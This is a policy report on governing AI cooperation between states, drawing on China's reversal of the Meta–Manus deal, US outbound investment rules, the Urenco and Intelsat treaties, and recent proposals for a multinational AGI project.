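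The third step is the weakest. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the original Chinese company no longer existed by the time of the sale. It is therefore hard to say which domestic business Meta came to control. O'Melveny and Chambers point out that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company, which might mean that the office disregarded the corporate structure. But Xinhua's English version has "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" seems to mean the deal itself. The wording is too ambiguous to settle the question, and no court will settle it because Chinese law makes these decisions final.

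Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that an investor with a minority stake has control under this system if the stake gives it material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A foreign partner with 30% of a joint AI laboratory and a veto over its research could therefore need clearance.

China also had to enforce the order outside its territory. Morgan Lewis says its ability to do so depends on what the parties still have at stake in China. Founders may have family there, and a buyer may have suppliers or customers. Meta, for example, sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters. The order would have been much harder to enforce against founders with no ties to China and a buyer with no business there.

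Singapore had the more conventional claims to jurisdiction, since the company was registered and most of its staff worked there. It did not stop the sale. Asked in parliament whether the competition authority was reviewing the sale, Gan (2026) replied in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* that merger notification in Singapore is voluntary. Singapore did not publicly resist the reversal either. Caixin Global (2026) reported that its first public comment came in July, when the minister Chee Hong Tat said that China's intervention had not violated local laws.

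### The American rule that pulls the other way

The United States gave Manus a reason to leave China. Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury's outbound investment rule has restricted what Americans may finance in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The Treasury reviewed Benchmark's investment in Manus under the rule in May 2025, according to the research company Sacra.

The rule binds Americans and not the Chinese companies they invest in. It covers buying shares, some loans and, by name, entering a joint venture. The venture can be anywhere in the world, as long as the partner counts as Chinese and the American knows that the venture will do, or plans to do, the work that the rule lists. For AI, the duties depend partly on purpose and partly on how much computation went into training:

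| AI system that the Chinese partner or the venture develops | Duty of the American investor |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Must not invest |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Must not invest |
| Made only or intentionally for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Must not invest, whatever the size |
| Trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and not in the rows above | Must notify the Treasury |

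Some smaller systems also require notification, such as those intended for cybersecurity or controlling robots. The roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips that a Chinese customer can rent abroad under the American remote-access rule would pass 10²³ FLOP in about four days but need more than a year to reach 10²⁵.

If an American company and a Beijing laboratory set up a jointly owned firm in Singapore to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the American company would break the rule even if all the chips and staff were in Singapore. It is less clear that the FLOP limits would have covered Manus. Zhou attributes part of its value to "multi-model orchestration", software that divides work among several models, which a company can build without training a large model itself.

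A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, registration or main place of business in China, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. A startup can therefore stop counting as Chinese by moving abroad and selling enough shares to foreigners. Morgan Lewis describes contracts in which investors require key staff to leave China and the company to stop serving Chinese customers, sometimes by blocking Chinese internet addresses. These steps reduce the risk under American law, but a Chinese regulator may see them as an organised removal of technology from China.

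Morgan Lewis also sees a feedback loop. If China can still undo the sale of a company that has left, American officials may conclude that the company never really left and that investing in it remains dangerous. This is a plausible prediction of how officials will think, but it goes rather far as a reading of the American rule. That rule depends mainly on ownership and location, and the power to block one sale is much less than the power to run a company.

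Congress has since codified the programme in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The Act still covers joint ventures (*COINS Act*, 2026). It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the countries of concern, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) lists high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems among the newly covered technologies.

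The Act's changes don't apply until the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027 (Skadden, *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026). Until then, the 2025 rule and its FLOP thresholds stay in force. The Treasury could change the thresholds in the new regulations, so partners planning a venture for late 2027 can't be sure which models will exceed them.

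### China's draft list of 23 technologies

Morgan Lewis gives a practical reason why China used an investment review against Manus. China's export control catalogue had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models, and export controls would not have let officials undo a completed sale.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed filling the gap in the catalogue with controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign partner could not have a copy of such a model on its own servers until the export was permitted. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese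 AI* (2026).

The draft has large exemptions. AsiaOne reports that it does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign customer could keep using a restricted model that runs in China. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

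The two governments therefore restrict different things. The United States restricts large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies and has dropped its export classification for model weights. China would restrict copies of some models but not remote use of them. A joint venture with partners in both countries could need American permission for its computing power and Chinese permission for its weights.

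### Protection and deterrence

Defenders of the order see the sale as a loss of something China had helped to build. According to the Chambers analysis, Manus's team used Chinese data, inexpensive engineers and cheap electricity to make a successful product, then moved the company abroad and sold it. If every promising startup did the same, Chinese AI would lose its best work just as it became valuable. Zhou adds that Meta would have gained skilled staff and data connected to China. A successful exit would also have shown other companies how to avoid review.

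The main worry on the other side is that the order will deter harmless deals. O'Melveny expects a "chilling effect" for businesses that began in China, wherever they are now. Malay Mail (2026) calls the decision a stark warning to startups that move to Singapore to raise foreign capital, a practice known as "Singapore washing". Chinese officials and state-linked media reject this reading. Deng reported in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* that the NDRC said it had never required technology firms to refuse foreign investment. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that banning this acquisition did not mean banning AI companies from going abroad.

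The order protected ownership better than technology, and a review before the sale closed would have protected more. Manus's $500 million in new funding suggests that the order did not ruin the company. But the order could still deter American investors, because they need to know which deals China will accept and the ruling gave no reasons.

The United States has also forced a sale on grounds of origin and control. It made the Chinese company ByteDance give up control of TikTok's American business, but Congress published its reasons and the Supreme Court heard the company's challenge. The result was a joint venture, formed in January 2026, in which American investors hold a majority and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. China's Measures also allow conditional approval, so China could have accepted a minority American stake in Manus or a licence for some of its technology. Nobody outside the talks knows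 whether officials offered either option. If the October list becomes final, it should make Chinese policy easier to predict, though a company whose technology is not on the list could still face a security review.

### What a treaty would have to settle

Neither China nor the United States broke a treaty over Manus, and international law has no rule for deciding which country's claim comes first. A company can usually obey both governments, but only by giving up the partnership. It can stay in China and do without much of the American money, or leave and risk an order that reverses its next deal. This choice would be a problem for a treaty meant to encourage countries to develop AI together. The members could agree that one government approves each venture and that the others must raise any objections within a fixed period. They would also have to promise not to undo an approved venture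 without new evidence.

Such a procedure would have to be quick. According to Morgan Lewis, a full Chinese security review can take about 150 working days, or seven months. Manus moved its headquarters and found a buyer in roughly that time. If a treaty had placed duties on AI companies according to where they were registered, Manus could have escaped those duties by moving to a country outside the treaty, long before most governments could have passed a new law.

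A treaty could instead cover the technology wherever the company takes it, as China tried to do. But several countries may have a fair claim to have developed the same model, and a non-party that hosts the company has no duty to enforce any of their claims. It would be more reliable for the treaty to make each member require government approval before certain models and know-how leave its territory, while the staff, computers and weights are still within its jurisdiction.

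## Urenco: three states enrich uranium together under a treaty

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created it under the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed on 4 March 1970. They wanted companies to develop enrichment technology, which was commercially valuable but could also help a country make nuclear weapons. States that build advanced AI together would have much the same problem.

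### One machine for power stations and bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form of the element that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3–5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the percentage by spinning a uranium gas very fast inside a tall, thin cylinder. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them.

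A plant that has enriched uranium to 4% has already done roughly three-quarters of the separation work needed to reach 90%, so an operator who wants material for a bomb mostly has to keep enriching. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes American officials' warnings, more than fifty years earlier, that a determined country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, though it would first have to solve some complex technical problems.

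### What the three governments promised

The *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1971) commits the three states to promoting joint companies that build and run centrifuge plants commercially, and bars them from exploiting the process commercially outside the partnership. A state that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer the work to the joint companies, and can go ahead separately only if they have not accepted within four months. These rules make it hard for a partner to learn from the others and then set up a rival.

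A Joint Committee supervises the companies. Each government has one representative and one vote, and every decision must be unanimous, so any of the three can block a proposal.

In Article VI of the Treaty of Almelo, the governments undertake, "jointly and separately", to ensure that nobody uses the venture's information, equipment or material to help any non-nuclear-weapon state get nuclear weapons. The wording is close to the assistance clause in Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article VI also binds the Netherlands and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons.

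Britain already had nuclear weapons, so this promise alone would not have stopped it from using Urenco's uranium in its own bombs. A separate paragraph therefore forbids the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

Inspection relies mostly on systems that predate the treaty. The treaty applies the safeguards of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which include checks on nuclear material, and any further duties a member owes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Britain was outside Euratom in 1970 and used its own accounting system. The governments agreed to consult and exchange visits to make sure these different procedures worked.

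An annex on secrecy sets common minimum standards, but each government applies them on its own territory through an agency it names. If secret material produced by the venture leaks, or someone reasonably suspects a leak, the Joint Committee must be told "without delay". Only the state where the leak occurred can investigate and prosecute. The others may send it evidence, and that state must tell them what happened.

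A member can leave on one year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years. After a member leaves, the weapons ban, safeguards and secrecy rules continue until the governments agree on permanent replacements. The Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*, records no withdrawal. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, because a state that leaves a joint laboratory keeps whatever its engineers have learned there.

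### The company under the treaty

The treaty gives each country an equal stake in the joint companies, but a government can nominate commercial companies to hold its share. The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of Urenco through holding companies, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE share the remaining third. The German state has a vote on the Joint Committee but owns no shares in Urenco.

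The partners also helped pay for plants in each other's countries. In June 1979 the British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that British Nuclear Fuels was contributing to the cost of the Almelo plant (Hansard, 1979). The company's Dutch and German counterparts were contributing to the British plant at Capenhurst.

Urenco's managers run a normal business in many respects. They sell enrichment to power companies, and the treaty requires the joint companies to do their best to meet orders from the three countries. But the managers need the Joint Committee for the decisions that could spread the technology or change who controls it:

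| Decision | Can the company decide alone? |
|---|---|
| Accept an ordinary order from a power company in the three countries | Yes |
| Choose the site of a major plant | No |
| Change the owners or the founding documents | No |
| Send centrifuge information outside the three countries, or license its use there | No |
| Export centrifuges or enriched uranium outside the three countries | No |
| Set the secrecy rules for a new design | No |

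The committee can also issue directives on these matters, which the companies must carry out. This avoids much of the difficulty over attribution. Britain does not have to prove that the Dutch government ordered a forbidden export, because the company needed British consent before it could export anything. The three governments also approve the companies' founding documents, so they can write the committee's powers into the rules that bind the managers. The new owners of a company like Manus, by contrast, could change its headquarters and partners without asking any government first.

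The unanimity rule lets one government hold up a sale that the other two want. The treaty provides for arbitration of disputes, but a member can also block arbitration by objecting on security grounds.

### Building in America and sharing with France

Urenco needed new agreements to open a plant in the United States, because the American government had not joined the Treaty of Almelo. In 1990, the United States and the three Urenco states agreed to protect the information that Urenco would send during the project's early stages. In July 1992, they signed the Treaty of Washington, which covers the plant itself and entered into force in 1995. Urenco (2017) says its American plant, in Eunice, New Mexico, enriches uranium under that treaty.

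The terms are in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), the German law approving the treaty. The United States, although a nuclear-weapon state, may use the technology, the plant and any nuclear material made with it only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". It may return the centrifuge technology only to the other members of the agreement. Before exporting the enriched uranium, it must obtain equivalent promises from the receiving government.

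The Europeans also had to protect their access to data from the plant, which American officials could classify as "Restricted Data" under American atomic energy law. The treaty therefore gives the three governments and Urenco a right of access to such data. Partners in an AI venture would face a similar question about access if engineers in the host country improved a model that came from abroad.

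The French nuclear company Areva wanted to replace its enrichment plant, which used an older method called gaseous diffusion. In November 2003 it agreed with Urenco to form a joint company, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), to develop and manufacture centrifuges. According to a French government memorandum to the Assemblée nationale, the companies needed a framework agreed between states before they could carry out their contracts. France and the three Urenco states provided it in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005 and in force from July 2006.

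Under the treaty, a committee of four governments supervises ETC by unanimous vote and must approve any change in the company's control (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2007). Urenco and Areva each owned half of ETC but planned to keep competing for enrichment customers. Each is entitled to as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs, and ETC may not discriminate between customers in the four countries. Any French plant using the technology must accept IAEA safeguards, and its operator may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

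The five governments made another agreement in Paris in February 2011 to cover any further American plants that Urenco or Areva might build with ETC's centrifuges. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) leaves the Eunice plant under the Treaty of Washington. Each time Urenco took its technology to a new country or gave it a new owner, the governments wrote another treaty.

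### Running a centrifuge without its design

The nuclear industry calls this way of supplying centrifuges a "black box". ETC builds the machines, and the operator connects them to the plant, feeds in gas and collects enriched uranium. The operator has no right to see how ETC makes them. It needs to know what pressure and speed a centrifuge can take, but it can learn this without knowing how to make the spinning cylinder.

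Several treaty clauses together create the black box. The Treaty of Washington treats information built into a centrifuge as classified, so the machine has the same protection as a drawing of it. Only people authorised by the American nuclear regulator or one of the European security agencies may have access. The American government may not use any transferred information it obtains for other purposes without the three governments' written consent. The Treaty of Cardiff adds that owning part of ETC, the centrifuge manufacturer, does not entitle a shareholder to classified information, so Areva could own half of the company and still receive its centrifuges as a customer.

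The arrangement still lets some American officials see the design. Classified information goes first to the regulator, which gives it an American security grade, and the Europeans must provide what the authorities need to protect it under American law. The agreement also depends a good deal on trust, because the American government is responsible for investigating leaks in the United States. Partners who trusted each other less would probably want their own inspectors at the plant.

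### How Khan got the designs

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. He never worked for Urenco directly, but according to an extract from a book published by Simon & Schuster, FDO was part of a contractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco.

*Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British archive file on the affair, describes confusion over his clearance. FDO gave him secret centrifuge papers although he should have seen only "restricted" ones, the lowest grade. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and went into the production area at Almelo, where people saw him with a writing pad. He was also allowed to take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation.

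Pakistan's rival India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister that September and translated the German designs late in the year. If those dates are right, he got his best access after he had decided to help. In mid-1975, according to a Dutch review published by Officiële bekendmakingen, he asked FDO's technical photographer, Frits Veerman, to photograph centrifuge drawings at his home. Khan's employers moved him off the centrifuge project that year, and he returned to Pakistan.

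It is less clear when the Dutch authorities became suspicious. According to the British file, there were no grounds to suspect Khan of collecting information for Pakistan before 1975, but Carnegie says Dutch intelligence began to monitor him soon after he joined FDO. Either way, the British and German governments did not hear of it for years. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after press allegations. Lamont gave Parliament the fullest account that December, in a debate recorded by Hansard (1979). He said the Netherlands had never asked the Joint Committee to approve Khan's access, had not told it when he left for Pakistan and had reported the breach long after it happened.

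Nobody gave Parliament a satisfactory reason for the delay. When asked again in January 1980, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said only that a confidential Dutch report examined how well officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard (1980)). Dawn's *Dutch court loses Dr Qadeer* reports that former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said the Netherlands had let Khan go at the request of American intelligence. According to Carnegie's chronology, American officials also twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could watch him further. If these accounts are right, at least some of the secrecy was deliberate, and a treaty duty to report "without delay" did not overcome it.

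### Which rules failed, and what changed

Lamont said the partners had always understood that people from a fourth country needed the Joint Committee's consent to see confidential information. Following that rule would have put Khan's name before all three governments. But the Treaty of Almelo doesn't mention the nationality of employees, so the rule was presumably in the detailed standards that the governments had agreed separately. The treaty doesn't mention subcontractors either, and the people at FDO who handed out the translation work were far removed from the committee whose permission they needed.

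The vetting was also unsuited to protecting this kind of information. *Part 1* explains that officials assumed anyone with a security clearance could safely see information useful for making nuclear weapons, but the clearance system had a different purpose. In the mid-1970s, officials may not have regarded Pakistan as a risk.

In September 1979 the Joint Committee concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle. It strengthened monitoring and asked the three national security authorities for regular reports (Hansard (1979)). Urenco's own review covered subcontracting. These changes were sensible, but each country's officials would still be reporting on their own performance. The governments later went further in the Treaty of Cardiff, which expressly denies people from outside the four countries access to information graded confidential or above unless the committee agrees.

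Export controls changed as well, because Pakistan needed thousands of parts. It bought 6,200 steel tubes and some inverters, electrical devices that can control a centrifuge's speed. Inverters also have ordinary uses, for example in textile mills, where they run spinning machines, and until November 1978 a British company could export them without a licence. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who pursued the affair, argued that Britain might have recognised the purpose of these orders sooner if the Dutch had told it about Khan. This seems right, and it is why the reporting rule mattered even after the drawings had gone. In early 1979 Britain extended its controls to parts for inverters and to equipment for making centrifuge components. By March 1980 it controlled exports of specially designed centrifuge equipment to every country, including its allies (Hansard (1980)).

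Britain and the United States also secretly lobbied other governments to stop sales to Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive (2011). These efforts made Pakistan's work harder but did not prevent it from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to a text published by Laka. In 2003, the seizure of centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya helped expose the network.

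A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court quashed the verdict because of procedural errors. The Dutch parliament discussed an adapted version of the investigators' report in 1980. The ministries published the original only in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. The earlier public version left out that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced design called the 4M (Kernenergie in Nederland).

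### Sealed chips and copied weights

An AI venture could try to build its own black box. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, support "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields a model and its data from the machine's owner. The model's developer could send encrypted weights to a partner's data centre and release the key only after verifying the chip's identity and confirming that it was running approved software. The partner could then offer the model to customers without being able to read the weights.

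This protection would have to be stronger than the casing of a centrifuge. An operator that cuts open a centrifuge and works out the design has one broken machine and must still learn to build thousands more, but an operator that breaks the protection on a server holding a complete model may get the whole model at once. Enriched uranium also reveals little about the machine that made it, whereas a host that sees a model's answers can use them to train another model.

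The bigger difference is the time available after a theft. Pakistan could not use Khan's drawings to enrich uranium until it had found special steel, electrical equipment and skilled engineers, and built a plant. It began buying parts in August 1975, and other governments were still trying to block its purchases four years later. A thief who copies model weights needs only enough chips to run the model, usually far fewer than the developer used to train it, and may be able to rent them. Reporting the theft to the partners could still help them look for the copy or prepare for its misuse, but they would not have years to stop the thief from using it.

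Knowledge of how to train a model is closer to Khan's drawings. Someone who leaves a laboratory with its training methods still needs many chips, a lot of data and capable colleagues to produce a comparable model, so export controls might delay the result. An AI treaty would therefore need its strictest access rules for finished weights, and could rely somewhat more on chip controls to limit the use of training methods.

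Urenco's rule on foreign staff would be harder to adopt. AI laboratories recruit from many countries, and they could lose some of their best researchers if every partner government had to approve each outsider. The partners could limit the requirement to people who can copy the weights or change the security around them, and let other staff use the model through a monitored connection. The rule would have to cover contractors too, including a translator on a short assignment.

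## Intelsat and the proposals for an AI project owned by several states

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It had dozens of member states by the mid-1970s, whereas Urenco has to satisfy only three governments, each with a veto. Intelsat let private companies own part of the organization and gave its largest users the most votes. The main recent proposals for an AI project owned by several states all cite Intelsat as a model or precedent.

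### One agreement for governments, another for telephone companies

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half the shares and the public held the rest, while the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. Forethought, a research organisation that works on how the world should handle very advanced AI, discusses this history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). According to the paper, the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone but wanted partners, partly to win friends in the Cold War and partly because it expected that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries.

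The United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's interim agreements in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would not fall below 50.5%, though the most important decisions also needed some votes from its partners. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk.

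The permanent arrangement dates from August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It consists of two linked agreements. Only states could join the first, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). Each state then had to sign the second, the Operating Agreement, or choose a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it instead. The United States chose Comsat. Countries where the state ran the telephones generally chose a ministry or a public authority.

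The signatories of the Operating Agreement provided the capital and took on duties directly towards Intelsat. Intelsat could therefore act against a company without waiting for the company's government to impose those duties by law. If a signatory broke the rules and did not correct the breach within three months, the board could suspend its rights, and the other signatories could expel it. Its government then had to take its place, name a replacement or leave Intelsat as well. But national law still governed relations between a government and its own signatory, so only American law determined how far the US government could instruct Comsat, the US signatory.

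A signatory's investment share normally equaled its share of all signatories' use of the satellites. A signatory with 10% of the use supplied 10% of the capital and received 10% of the payments to investors. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year. A signatory whose share rose from 10% to 12% paid for the extra two percentage points, and those whose shares fell got money back. All users, including those who had invested nothing, paid the same charge for the same type of service.

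Governments met in an Assembly of Parties, where each had one vote on long-term policy and on amendments to the treaty. The signatories had their own annual meeting, also with one vote each. A Board of Governors with about twenty members ran the business, and its votes were weighted by investment. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the other governors.

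If the governors could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their investments. With the United States at its 40% limit, the other governors had 60% of the votes, less than the two-thirds required. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could still approve a decision against its wishes. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

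### Consulting before competing

Intelsat's members hoped for a single global system, but the 1971 treaty did not forbid competitors. A member had to consult the others before the member itself, its signatory or any "person within the jurisdiction" of the member set up or used a separate international system. This included private companies that had not signed any agreement. The member had to provide all relevant information, and the Assembly then had six months to judge whether the new system was technically compatible with Intelsat and whether it would cause "significant economic harm".

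The Assembly could only make recommendations, and the duty to consult did not apply to systems built solely for national security or to states outside the treaty. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, although it remained small. A similar clause in an AI treaty would require members to disclose a planned training run, which could be useful, but it would not stop the run.

Competition from regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s undermined the arrangement. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries to keep customers, and the rule on equal charges made it cut them in poor countries too, where it faced less competition. The United States had also lost its Cold War reason for supporting the system. In 2001 the members privatised Intelsat.

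The treaty survived in amended form. ITSO, a smaller organisation of states, now reviews whether the private company follows public-service principles, such as non-discriminatory access and service for customers who depend on its satellites for vital connections (Omnilex's *Accord relatif à l'Organisation internationale de télécommunications par satellites*). The owners of an AI project might also want to sell it. Their treaty would need to specify which limits on training and on copying the weights the buyer must keep, because a state that sells its shares also gives up its vote.

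### Three designs for an AI project

Proposals for a shared AI project appeared in 2023, including the consortium that Andrea Miotti and others advocated. People often called the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. More recent proposals give more weight to commercial and military uses, which matter little at CERN.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. It calls the note work in progress and does not plan to take it further.

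*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have strong researchers and some computing power but are too small to keep up with the leading AI developers alone.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Belfield wrote it in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025.

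| | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders led by the United States; other countries may join, including China | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | The United States and democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth |
| Companies | Build the models under contract; may buy shares but not vote | Use and adapt the models; may contribute data | Invest, build the models and share the profits |
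| Votes | In proportion to equity; 52% for the United States | For the founders to settle | The United States decides after consulting the others |
| Weights | Encrypted and divided among the founders | For the founders to settle; probably licensed | Kept at the centre or sent to licensed bodies in member countries |
| Outsiders | Benefits if they accept a limit on training, otherwise no AI trade | May join as research partners | Adversaries get neither membership nor advanced chips |
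| Cost | Up to $1 trillion for the largest training run by 2030 | $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

### Who would decide

Forethought proposes the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as the project's founding members. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but Forethought leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later.

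Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries in good standing, and the last 23% would be sold in stages to later members, companies and individuals. The aim is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. Ordinary questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

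Requiring the founders' agreement protects the smaller members more than the two-thirds vote does, because shares owned by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, even if the reserved 10% could vote. That is 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note requires the two-thirds vote but not the founders' agreement, so the United States might be able to amend it alone. A cap like Intelsat's 40% would prevent this.

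Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions, because it would not accept deadlock or the risk of losing a vote. Allies would negotiate terms before they joined, and could later object or leave. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries' contributions affect how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. The right to leave gives some allies influence, since the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, but other allies have much less to withdraw.

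Abecassis and colleagues leave voting to the founders. They recommend that member states supervise the project and let its appointed managers act quickly, but they do not settle which decisions the states would keep for themselves. Urenco's governments had to list in a treaty the decisions they reserved.

### Who would hold the weights

In Forethought's plan, the project would own the models and pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. The nine founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key so that any six parts are enough to recover it and fewer than six reveal nothing about it.

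The weights are harder to protect when the project uses the model, because the chips have to work with them decrypted. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. If the American government seized those data centres while the model was running, dividing the key would help only if the hardware also hid the weights from whoever controlled the building. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". It would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. If each leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop the whole project, which would give it much more power than its vote does.

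Belfield would put the main data centres in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. Member countries could use the finished model over a network, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public body in each country. The licensee would adapt the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under the supervision of inspectors. Unlike fuel, which a power station uses up, weights can be copied in secret, and the licensee would still have the original to show an inspector.

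The bridge powers could license their models, run them centrally for members or publish them. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration, with access that might depend on each member's contribution. They point out that AI companies protect their methods mainly as trade secrets rather than with patents. The founders would therefore need rules about what departing researchers may take with them.

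### How outsiders would fit in

Members of Forethought's proposed project would need its approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not automate much of AI research. The project could change the limit as training methods improved.

A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably kept to the same limit and did not attack members, including by cyberattack. It could then buy access to some of the models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused these conditions would lose all AI-related trade with members.

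This fits the Vienna Convention's rules on non-parties, because it imposes no duty on them. But the pressure on a non-party depends on how much it needs the trade. A country that can make enough of its own chips might give up the trade and train whatever it likes.

Belfield would use the supply of chips to put pressure on companies as well as countries. Once the partnership had proved itself, manufacturers would sell their most advanced chips to it first, and perhaps only to it. When the partnership moved to the next generation, it could pass its older chips to licensed bodies in member countries. Private developers would face no ban on large training runs, but they would have trouble getting the hardware and might prefer to join. Belfield thinks the partnership would be unlikely to invite adversaries, because of the risk of espionage.

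The bridge powers aim to depend less on American and Chinese models, whose suppliers could withdraw them or raise their prices. They would not restrict anyone else's training. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the partnership would still need American-designed chips at first. The US government could therefore attach conditions to the supply of those chips, as it has done in Abu Dhabi.

### What it would cost

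Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and that the cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, reaching $6.6 billion in 2028. The chip cluster for such a run would cost $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028. These figures exclude researchers' pay and failed experiments. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable and cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

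Belfield looks further ahead, to a possible training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the whole Abu Dhabi campus is due to draw. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about 150 times the bridge powers' estimate for 2028. Part of the difference may arise because one estimate counts a whole cluster and the other counts only a share of its working life. Even so, the estimates are too far apart for a finance ministry to set a budget from them.

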